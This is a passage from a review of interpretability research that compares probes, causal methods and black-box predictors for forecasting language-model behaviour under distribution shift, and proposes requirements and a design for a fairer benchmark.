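|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
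| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the three methods that use internal activations performed equally well when the language stayed the same. When it changed, the ordinary probe's performance dropped three times as much as that of the causal methods. The value probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.063. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. This result may not apply to how people use gpt-oss, because it normally reasons before it answers and here it had to judge without reasoning.

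The gain for Qwen3-Coder is also limited to differences between problems. A predictor can raise its AUROC over all programs by recognising problems on which the model is a poor judge, even if it can't tell good verdicts from bad ones on the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the ordinary probe and both causal methods all scored between 0.616 and 0.618. An account of how the model reaches its verdicts should also help predict whether its verdict on an individual program is right, but the causal methods did not help more than the ordinary probe.

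Every method did worse when the benchmark changed. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. When trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, all the trained predictors of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts scored below chance, between 0.453 and 0.485, while output confidence scored 0.552. In the other direction, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695 and the ordinary probe 0.516, but output confidence scored 0.669 without any training. For gpt-oss, no method exceeded 0.61 in either direction.

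### Random subspaces and interchange accuracy

To check whether the value probe transferred well just because it had only six inputs, Campos and colleagues trained value probes on three random six-dimensional subspaces of the same layer. On Qwen3-Coder, these probes scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in a new language. The probe on the learned subspace scored between 0.70 and 0.75, so the learned directions matter for transfer.

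Comparing the learned directions with six random ones can't show that the learned directions matter because of their causal role. Six random directions out of thousands will usually contain little information about the verdict, while the learned ones contain a great deal. A stricter control would use six directions chosen, without any interventions, because they predict the verdict on familiar programs. This control would also separate the effect of the subspace from the effect of training, since the value probe learned to read verdicts while the ordinary probe learned to recognise correct ones.

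Counterfactual simulation did no better than the value probe on Qwen3-Coder, with an average difference of 0.000. Once the subspace had been found, intervening again on each new program added nothing. By contrast, counterfactual simulation was clearly the stronger method on ordinary language. A likely reason for the difference is that the verdict on a program is already almost the output, so little remaining computation could override it.

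High interchange accuracy was also a poor guide to which subspaces would predict well. On gpt-oss, swapping the subspaces in layers 17 to 21 transferred the verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but value probes on them scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than probes on random subspaces. In layers 11 and 13, swaps transferred the verdict only 54% to 64% of the time, yet the probes scored 0.56 to 0.68. On Qwen3-Coder, however, subspaces with 95% interchange accuracy were still useful for prediction.

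A network has to carry its answer to the output whether the answer is right or wrong, so high interchange accuracy in a late layer can be as uninformative as it is for the trivial causal model that returns the source's answer. Across the subspaces Huang and colleagues tried, higher interchange accuracy generally went with better prediction, but some representations in early layers had strong causal effects and were still weak predictors after a shift. They suggest that the network computes these easy early steps correctly even when its final answer is wrong. To predict errors, researchers need to find the step where the errors arise.

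### Predicting a verdict and predicting a program

Campos and colleagues then used the same subspaces to predict whether the program itself was correct. The two labels differ whenever the model misjudges a program, for instance by rejecting a correct one.

The causal advantage disappeared in comparisons with the best non-causal method. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, the value probe averaged 0.810, the ordinary probe 0.790 and output confidence 0.755. Another non-causal method, which uses the main direction of difference between passing and failing programs, averaged 0.799, and the best non-causal method for each pair of languages scored 0.010 higher than the value probe. For gpt-oss, the value probe was significantly worse than the best non-causal method, by 0.068.

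A subspace that controls the verdict has no special connection with whether the program works. The model wrote the program, but in an earlier run and through a computation that nobody had tried to locate. This supports the earlier point that a benchmark should score an explanation of a behaviour on that behaviour. If the team had tested only program correctness, as most previous work on code did, they would have found no benefit from causal location.

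Predictors of program correctness did transfer between benchmarks, largely because they detected difficult problems. On familiar languages, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's activations before the model wrote any code scored 0.891, while one that read them after the model had processed the finished program scored 0.886.

*Unsure but Certain* (2026) found a similar separation in LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradually filling in a masked passage. It reports a direction in the model that predicts whether its answer to a maths problem is correct. Steering along this direction changed how strongly the model endorsed its own answer, far more than steering along random directions of equal size, but did not change its accuracy. The direction worked across different kinds of noise in the prompt but had to be refitted for each new task.

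### How much explanation these predictors contain

Counterfactual simulation comes closer to a mechanistic prediction than anything in the probing benchmarks. It uses a stated variable, a location found by intervention, and an account of what answer each value of the variable should produce. Its score depends on whether the network behaves according to that account. A probe at the causal variable uses only the location, and its weights are still learned from labels of right and wrong answers. Value probing lies between the two because it reads the variable's value but assumes the later layers will use it in the usual way.

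Even counterfactual simulation makes only a limited prediction. It needs the model's answer to the new prompt, or at least the activations from running it, so it can't predict the model's behavior in advance. A low score indicates that the known variable probably did not produce the answer in the usual way, but it doesn't identify what did or what wrong answer to expect next time. This fits the more modest use of explanations, as a guide to when to stop relying on them.

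The choice of shifts limits the result further. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task's mechanism and deliberately avoid changing how the task should be solved. That makes sense when the aim is to predict mistakes on the same task. But a user may also give a model a task that requires a different method, and the old causal model would not provide any information about the right answer there.

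Some changes of wording barely affect the mechanism. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaced the places and objects in indirect-object sentences with new ones. The model's preference for the right name fell only from 3.73 to 3.47 in log-odds, and the attention heads known to matter for the task had much the same effect as before. A mechanistic account generalizes easily to such sentences, but most other predictors would too. The ten shifts used on Llama were harder, since each made the model less accurate, but they were still much milder than a change that makes the model use an unknown part of the network.

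### Other tests from 2026

Later results have been mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions in Llama models that separate true from false statements across many kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and others that work for only one kind. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along each direction while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the specialised directions made it favour the right answer more, by 0.05 in log-probability on average. The general direction, which generalised best as a predictor, made it favour the right answer less, by 0.07. The effects are small, and Ying and colleagues think the general direction may have done badly because it mixes factual truth with patterns related to flattering users. Still, the result counts against a simple rule that the features with the most useful causal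 effects also transfer best.

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, used interventions to predict whether a model's answer was correct, without a causal model of the task. They found the word that the model's later layers seemed most ready to produce, steered the activations towards or away from it, and recorded the smallest push that changed the answer. Wrong answers changed more easily than right ones in all three models and on all five question sets, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.75. These tests used familiar kinds of question, so they do not show whether the measure would still work on unfamiliar ones.

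In computer vision, *Inside-Out* derives measures from circuits inside vision transformers to help choose a model before deployment and to monitor its performance on shifted data without labels. The goal is to estimate how well a model does on a whole dataset, which is easier than predicting whether each answer is correct.

A public contest now addresses the question with much harder problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants take an olympiad problem that a model has solved and predict whether it will still answer correctly when the problem changes in a specified way. Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program, so the organisers can generate as many altered problems as they need, each with a known answer. Entrants can use the model's internals or its behaviour. In the organisers' first trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning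 model, a probe on the last token of the problem was right up to 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures vary by 7 to 10 points between test samples, and neither method uses an explanation of how the model solved the problem.

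## Prediction from patterns that do not cause the behaviour

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the features that predicted errors best had a causal role. But Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found that an internal pattern can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025, since revised), they used attention patterns on familiar data to predict how small transformers would treat a new kind of data. They then found that some patterns associated with a behaviour work against it.

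### Two rules that agree in training

Each model read a string of brackets and labelled it true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training labels:

- Counting rule: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting rule: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and, at every position j, o(j) ≥ c(j).

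The two rules give different results for the string "())(". It satisfies the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but it breaks the nesting rule because its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened (o(3) = 1 and c(3) = 2).

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, such as "(())", and half satisfied neither, such as "()))", so a model could label all of them correctly using either rule. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule. A model's score was the percentage of these strings it labelled false. A model that applied the nesting rule perfectly would score 100%, and one that applied the counting rule perfectly would score 0%.

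The 270 models had one to three layers and differed in the number of attention heads, the random seed and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, though only three followed the nesting rule perfectly.

Eighteen models instead labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar data. If so, it affects the output only on new inputs, like the gate in the earlier two-variable network.

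### Reading the rule from attention

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of the string, where the model produces its label. They call a position a violation if o(j) < c(j) there. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more weight than every other position, or every violation less. They looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings containing both kinds of position, and found two main types:

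- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations.
- Sign-matching heads attend more to violations if the last symbol is itself a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions.

On "()))", violation-detecting heads and sign-matching heads both attend to the third and fourth symbols. On "())(", a violation-detecting head attends to the third symbol, and a sign-matching head attends to the other three.

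A model that only counts brackets does not need to distinguish violations of the nesting rule, so a head that tracks them suggests that the model follows the rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the new strings false. About a third of the models that labelled most of these strings false had no such head, so the method missed them.

Li and colleagues also used AUROC to compare three ways of predicting whether an unseen model would follow the nesting rule. The first used the presence of a tracking head. The second used a classifier trained on general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, which are defined without reference to nesting. The third used only the model's depth, number of heads and weight decay.

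| Predictor | Random selection of unseen models | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Model and training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, they predicted better than anything inside the model. Their performance was almost certain to fall to 0.54 on the withheld groups, because the models in each group had the same depth and weight decay. The attention patterns could still distinguish between those models, so they contain information that the settings do not.

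The general statistics were slightly more accurate than the tracking heads in both tests, so interpreting the heads in terms of nesting did not improve accuracy. The interpretation gives a reason to expect the connection before anyone sees how the models treat new strings, whereas the classifier has to learn it from models whose behaviour is known. The comparison did not include output probabilities on familiar strings, which a black-box predictor could have used.

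Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate attention analysis as failing all three criteria. These results are evidence against their rating on prediction, at least for small models.

### Removing the patterns

To test whether the heads help produce the behaviour, Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. A transformer can in principle still follow the nesting rule under this constraint. The score on new strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as we would expect if those heads support the rule, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Yet both types of head predicted about equally well that a model followed the nesting rule.

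A component can predict a behaviour while working against it. People who take blood-pressure tablets tend to have higher blood pressure than people who don't, although the tablets lower it. Suppose training gives some models a circuit that pushes towards nesting with a strength of 3, and the same models usually develop a head that pushes the other way with a strength of 1. The net push is 2, so these models follow the nesting rule, and the presence of the head is a good predictor that they do. Removing the head raises the push to 3. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads either are a side effect of learning the nesting rule or malfunction on the new strings.

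Successfully predicting behaviour from a model's internals therefore does not show that anyone has found the mechanism. A researcher who saw only the prediction results could easily have concluded that sign-matching heads carry out the nesting rule.

The reversal appeared when Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the predictor does, ablation tended to lower the score for both types of head. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and work against it, but not that the patterns used for prediction generally do so.

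The score rises whenever a model answers "false" more often, so a bias towards "false" might also explain the result. A strong general bias is unlikely, because half of the familiar strings are true and accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed. A slight bias that affects only borderline strings is harder to rule out.

Li and colleagues also tried ablating heads one at a time and replacing each head's attention pattern with its average. The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this averaging as a partial remedy for the unnatural states that ablation can create. Both variants gave the same pattern of results, though removing a single head had smaller effects.

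### Heads that change role on new data

Spreading attention equally lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. Across models, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on new data. A researcher who ablated a head on familiar strings and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the head did not matter.

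Heads can also behave differently on new data. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last symbol is never a violation and a sign-matching head should attend to positions that are not violations. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations instead. None of the violation-detecting heads made the opposite switch.

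The training data may explain this. A familiar string that contains a violation never ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, because such a string would satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Two heads could therefore behave identically on all familiar strings with violations but differ on the new strings, if one treats an equal count like a surplus of opening brackets and the other like a surplus of closing ones. On this account, the head's computation has not changed, but the description "sign-matching" was too imprecise to cover equal counts. Either way, a description of a head that researchers have verified on familiar data may be wrong on other data.

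It is unclear how often this happens in larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed a version of GPT-2 while its training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads continued to help the model continue repeated sequences after the switch. But the two collections were similar, and the paper notes that a switch to code or other languages might have had more effect.

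*Certified Circuits* (2026) searched image models for the circuit behind each category, using ordinary photographs and then altered image sets. Leaving out unstable parts made the circuits overlap more, but on one set of unusual images the overlap varied greatly between categories. New data had a stronger effect in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026), which studied language models whose heads used different mathematical functions to compute attention. The choice of function had little influence on familiar text, but it mattered much more on unfamiliar text and changed how individual heads behaved.

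### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. The models had six layers and differed essentially only in their random seeds. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" became "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because these were always the same word in the training data. The two are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the main-clause rule moves "does" and the other rule moves "doesn't".

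This time the predictive pattern was an attention head in the first three layers that gave the main clause's auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The reported results imply that about 45 of these 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 models without one. Having the head therefore predicted following the rule, but less strongly than the corresponding pattern did for brackets.

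Ablating these heads changed almost nothing. The average probability of choosing the main clause's auxiliary rose by 0.2 percentage points with one ablation method and fell by 0.7 with another, and neither change was statistically significant. All 59 models kept perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. The heads may be a by-product of learning the main-clause rule, or other parts of the model may do the same job when the heads are removed. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal in the bracket models an existence proof rather than a general result.

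### Whether prediction is enough

In the philosophy of science, instrumentalists regard theories as tools for predicting what we can observe, while realists think a good theory describes things that exist, such as quarks. Li and colleagues side with the instrumentalists. They treat nesting as part of a scientific model of the network and think it is enough to infer nesting from the traces it leaves. They consider predicting what the network does with unseen inputs a standard of understanding in its own right, which researchers can use alongside tests by intervention.

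They compare their approach with genetics, where researchers have used correlations to link red hair to painkiller tolerance. Interventions can mislead in genetics too. Editing a gene can activate a tumour-suppressing protein, so experimenters may unknowingly select cells in which this protein is defective.

Realists can reply that a correlation across a population of models gives no reason to expect the same correlation in a new kind of model or input. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue similarly against judging interpretability purely by practical success. Success on a stand-in task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the stand-in but fail at the goal. In the bracket models, tracking heads might accompany the nesting rule because of something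 peculiar to small transformers trained on this task. Checking whether the connection holds in another kind of model requires knowing how such models behave on new data, which is a version of the extrapolator's circle.

This worry has a precedent. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures meant to predict how well image classifiers would do on new examples. For each measure, it found at least one experimental setting in which the measure always predicted the wrong direction of change. Averages over many settings had hidden these failures.

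The test on unseen combinations of settings partly answers the realist, because tracking heads still predicted better than chance. But the task and the kind of shift stayed the same. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that researchers lack clear principles for deciding which other models a finding covers. In language models of four sizes, with nine random seeds each, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at a similar point in training, but their position in the network varied more. So some regularities hold across models, but researchers have to establish which ones. This is difficult for a large commercial model, because nobody has hundreds of comparable models whose behaviour on the new data is already known.

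*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends realism with the no-miracles argument, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes did not exist. The sign-matching heads also pose a difficulty for realists, because they exist and predict well, but the natural guess about what they do is wrong. Predictive success can therefore support the claim that a structure is present without supporting an account of its role. Careful interventions on familiar strings would not have corrected the guess, since they had so little effect.

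### What each view implies for benchmarks

For an instrumentalist, a benchmark should score predictions of what models do on unseen data, whatever method produces them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) does this with 1,444 trained models, which it supplies for testing methods that predict performance on shifted data. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging an insight by whether it enables concrete decisions outside interpretability research. By either standard, a probe can be as good as a causal explanation. Probing benchmarks would then be fair tests of interpretability if their labels recorded the model's behaviour, though winning one would not show that anyone understood the mechanism.

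Such benchmarks still need strong comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper shares the practical outlook but warns that a benchmark of usefulness can also reward false discoveries without a suitable control. For the bracket models, an AUROC of 0.85 is unimpressive because the model and training settings alone reach 0.95.

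A realist would also want a benchmark to include new kinds of model and shift, and to check the proposed mechanism by intervening on the new data. The instrumentalist standard is adequate for choosing among models from a well-studied family, but it is too weak to test whether mechanistic explanations extrapolate better than behavioural evidence, because a correlation that holds only within one population could score best. A benchmark that verified mechanisms only on familiar data would also be too weak, since it would have missed most of what the attention heads did on the new strings.

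## What a test of mechanistic understanding would require

Each problem with the experiments so far suggests a requirement for a better experiment. The aim is to test whether mechanistic explanations predict a model's behaviour under distribution shift better than behavioural evidence does.

### Six requirements

The test should score predictions of what the model does. If the labels record something else, such as a user's intent, a correct explanation of the model can score worse than an incorrect one.

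Researchers should write down the explanation and the range of inputs it covers before anyone sees the shifted data, then derive the prediction from what they wrote. Otherwise they could adjust the explanation or its range to fit the results. Eftekharizadeh used a strict version of this rule, with one set of questions for building each method, a second for settling choices such as the layer, and a third for a single final analysis. Eftekharizadeh could not replace a method that failed the final analysis, because trying methods until one works will eventually produce a success by chance.

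Competitors need equal data, computing power and access to the model. Otherwise, unequal resources may explain a gap between their scores, as they may have when Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors.

The controls should include both random features and features that predict the behaviour without causing it. Beating only random directions, as the value probe for verdicts on code did, is too easy. If the test uses interventions, the real and control interventions should change the activations by similar amounts. Eftekharizadeh found that giving two directions the same length does not ensure this.

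The test should include some shifts that break a correlation but leave the mechanism intact, and others that change which parts of the network are active. If it used only the first kind, it would never open a gate like the one in sign(a + 2cb), so incomplete explanations would score too well. A test with only the second kind would mainly measure whether researchers had found every hidden part.

Finally, the test must score wrong explanations lower than right ones. On the small XOR networks, two incompatible algorithms both scored perfectly. Researchers can check for this problem by submitting a deliberately wrong explanation and seeing whether it scores lower.

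These requirements are demanding. None of the four families of methods that Lee and colleagues rate meets even their three looser criteria.

### Benchmarks that locate circuits and variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark with two tracks. In the first, a method has to find a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for how a model does a task. The benchmark gives everything outside the circuit the activations from a different input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

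f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the model's log-odds for the right answer over the other input's answer. "Nothing" means that every component takes its activation from the other input. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so the best score is 0. For GPT-2 on indirect-object sentences, random circuits scored 0.75 and several methods scored 0.02 or 0.03.

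The second track uses interchange intervention accuracy to test whether a method has located a causal variable. One causal model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, it carries 1 and returns 42. If we replace that carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the causal model returns 32. If the method has located the carry in the language model, replacing the activations there with those from 30 + 47 should make the language model answer 32 too.

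Distributed alignment search generally did best on this track, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the activations' raw components. But no method found convincing evidence of the carry. The highest accuracy at any layer was 44% for Gemma 2 2B, which is about chance, and 65% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, distributed alignment search reached 84% to 100%.

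An explanation can therefore fail on this benchmark, which is a strength, but the reason for a failure may be unclear. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that simple methods miss. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team in a later contest made significant gains on the second track with non-linear maps. Such maps can find variables that linear ones miss, but they may also make it easier to fit a wrong causal model, much as a large probe can learn random labels.

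The benchmark is less suited to testing extrapolation. Its second track discards every example that the model gets wrong, so it can't show whether an explanation predicts errors. The benchmark also compares the methods only with one another, not with a black-box predictor.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of a control for features that are merely decodable. The researchers looked for the part of an activation that stores one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent. If we copy the continent feature from Tokyo to Paris, Llama 2 7B should output Asia as Paris's continent but still output French as its language. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the chosen attribute and one for leaving the others unchanged.

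| What the swap replaces | Score on new cities, people and so on | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions a probe uses to read the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The probe's directions scored 11 to 15 points below the best method, probably in part because that method was trained on the same two goals that the benchmark measures. A low score can also result from the model rather than the method. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, perhaps because Llama does not store them separately. Even a perfect score would show only where the model stores an attribute, not how the model will use it on an unfamiliar kind of input.

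### Models with planted mechanisms

Because nobody knows the full mechanism of an ordinary language model, some researchers build models whose mechanism they know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The compiled model implements the program exactly but differs from a trained network in that most of its weights are zero.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic examples by training 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they made the same swaps in the circuit and in the matching parts of the network, and penalised any difference in output. They also penalised the network when a swap outside the circuit changed its output. Without this second penalty, a network could match the circuit on every swap while other parts still influenced its answers.

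They then used 16 of the models to compare methods for finding circuits. A method called ACDC, which intervenes on connections, clearly beat one that learns which components to keep. Earlier tests, which relied largely on circuits people had worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

A planted circuit can also show when a good score is misleading. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, intervening on every connection gave the best circuits for GPT-2 on indirect-object sentences. But on a model with a planted circuit for the same task, the method's AUROC for identifying the true connections was 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random scores. The method is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of the failure.

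These comparisons score whether a method finds the right connections. Researchers could also test whether the resulting explanation predicts the model's outputs on shifted inputs, but the models from Gupta and colleagues are not ideal for this. Their training stops parts outside the circuit from affecting the output, but only on inputs like those in the task. On shifted inputs, these parts might affect the output, in which case the planted circuit would no longer be the full explanation.

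Compiled models avoid this problem because the program determines what they do with every input they accept. An organiser could compile a program that contains a gate, give researchers only inputs that keep the gate closed, and see whether they find the gate in the weights.

### Proofs that depend on an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy the numbers they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs.

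The proof assumed the worst possible value for anything in the network that the explanation did not cover, so a bad explanation makes the guarantee weaker but never false.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy, average over models | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check the network's three paths separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
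| The same, but ignore which parts barely vary | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

A mechanistic explanation of the model makes the proof far shorter but weakens the guarantee, because the explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that the explanation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

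A guarantee about average accuracy can still say little about a shift. If a model is right on at least a share b of all inputs, its accuracy on a subset that makes up a share s of them is at least

1 − (1 − b)/s

With b = 0.953, this guarantees 53% accuracy on a subset containing a tenth of the inputs, and nothing on a subset containing less than 4.7% of them. Researchers can prove a separate guarantee for shifted inputs, but only if they can specify those inputs in advance.

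Model size is a greater obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices of a one-layer network separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. The problem is likely to be worse in models with dozens of layers.

### Removing a misleading cue

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to repair a classifier. In the SHIFT experiment from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), people inspected the latents that most affected the classifier and removed those they judged irrelevant. Marks regards this as a fair test.

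The classifier had to tell nurses from professors using activations from a language model with 70 million parameters. In the classifier's training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. Its accuracy on balanced data was only 63%, but rose to 93% after SHIFT and some further training, matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data from the start.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies gave 93.7% accuracy for a classifier that read layer 1 of the model. Marks and colleagues used layer 4, however. At that layer, deleting the words gave 86.5%, slightly less than the 88.5% from removing 55 latents without further training.

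The post also shows that SHIFT depended heavily on individual words. Removing only the ten latents that read the model's initial word vectors gave 85.6% accuracy. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy for the worst-served group of people was 58.5%, compared with 76% when all 55 were removed.

A commenter on the post distinguishes whether a method works as intended from whether it beats simpler methods. SHIFT removed the influence of gender, but it may have worked only because its effect was close to deleting gendered words. If so, it could fail wherever word deletion fails.

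The experiment has a real shift and needs no labelled data from the new setting. But it scores the classifier on people's true professions, and nobody had to predict what the biased classifier would do. A stricter version would test whether people who had examined the latents could predict the biased classifier's errors on individual biographies better than people who had seen only its answers.

### Predicting a failure from a mechanism

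Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model represents the number of characters on the current line as a position along a curve in its activations, and attention heads use this to estimate how much room is left. Gurnee and colleagues used this explanation to find character sequences that disrupt the counting, and likened these sequences to visual illusions.

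This is close to the kind of prediction the dispute is about. It concerns the model's own behaviour on unusual inputs, and the mechanism provides the reason to expect a failure. Someone who knew only that the model usually breaks lines correctly would have little reason to try these sequences.

To turn the finding into a comparison, researchers could use the explanation to list sequences that should disrupt the count and sequences that should not. A black-box predictor would then classify the same sequences. Trial and error could also find sequences that disrupt the count, so both methods should get the same number of attempts before making their final predictions.

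### A complete experiment

An experiment that meets all six requirements could have two stages. The first would check the scoring on 40 small compiled transformers, half of them with a gate that stays closed on familiar inputs. The organisers would submit each model's true program as an explanation, along with a wrong version that agrees with it on at least 95% of familiar inputs. If the true program did not score clearly higher than the wrong one on shifted inputs, the organisers would need to fix the test. In the second stage, researchers who had not seen the programs would try to explain the same models, which would show how often they find a gate.

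The second stage would use two open-weight language models with about 8 billion parameters and test ten behaviours in each. Every behaviour would have two outcomes, such as refusing a request or complying. All teams would get 2,000 familiar prompts per behaviour, the model's responses, and equal computing and working time. A separate group would write 20,000 shifted prompts per behaviour. Half would break correlations in the familiar prompts, and half would aim to activate different parts of the network. After the predictions were final, the organisers would use interventions to check whether each shift had its intended effect.

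| Competitor | What it uses to predict the outcome | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A written account, turned into a short program that reads only the variables it names | This is the claim under test |
| Wrong explanation | The same program with one step changed | A test that it can pass is too easy |
| Black-box predictor | Prompts, responses and output probabilities | This is the main rival |
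| Ordinary probe | Whichever layer works best on familiar data | It shows the value of activations alone |
| Probe at the explained location | The same activations as the explanation | It shows the value of location alone |
| Probes on control directions | Random directions, and directions chosen only because they predict the behaviour | They show whether causal role matters |

Nobody could see the model's response to a shifted prompt before predicting it. Methods that read activations could use only the first half of the layers. The black-box team could run the model on other prompts, including questions about how it would respond.

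The competitors would agree on most prompts, so the organisers would draw 400 shifted prompts per behaviour at random from those on which the explanation and the best black-box predictor disagree. With two possible outcomes, exactly one of them is right each time. If they disagree on a share d of all shifted prompts, and the explanation is right on a share p of these, its advantage in overall accuracy is

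d·p − d·(1 − p) = d(2p − 1)

With d = 10% and p = 60%, the advantage is only 2 percentage points. A win on the disagreements could support the claim without mattering much in practice, so the organisers should report both numbers.

The number of behaviours matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose p varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 400 prompts per behaviour, the sampling error is about 2.5 points, so the standard error of the average over 20 behaviours is √(15² + 2.5²)/√20, or about 3.4 points. If the true average were 60%, the result would differ significantly from 50% about four times in five. Using ten times as many prompts would hardly reduce the standard error.

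The organisers would compare the explanation with each of the other competitors in the same way and agree beforehand on how to interpret the results.

| Result on shifted prompts | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The explanation beats the black-box predictor and every probe, and the wrong explanation does worse | Evidence for the claim |
| The explanation and the probe at the same location do equally well, and both beat the black-box predictor | Location helps, but the rest of the explanation adds nothing |
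| The explanation wins only when the parts it describes remain in control, and its stated range excluded the other cases | Evidence for a narrower claim |
| The explanation loses to the black-box predictor within its stated range | Evidence against the claim |
| The wrong explanation does as well as the original | No evidence either way |

An explanation need not give a prediction for prompts outside its range, but the organisers would count how often it gave none. If it gave none for more than half of the shifted prompts, that would count against the claim even if its predictions for the rest were usually right, because researchers want explanations for exactly those unfamiliar cases.

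### Cost, scale and cheap probes

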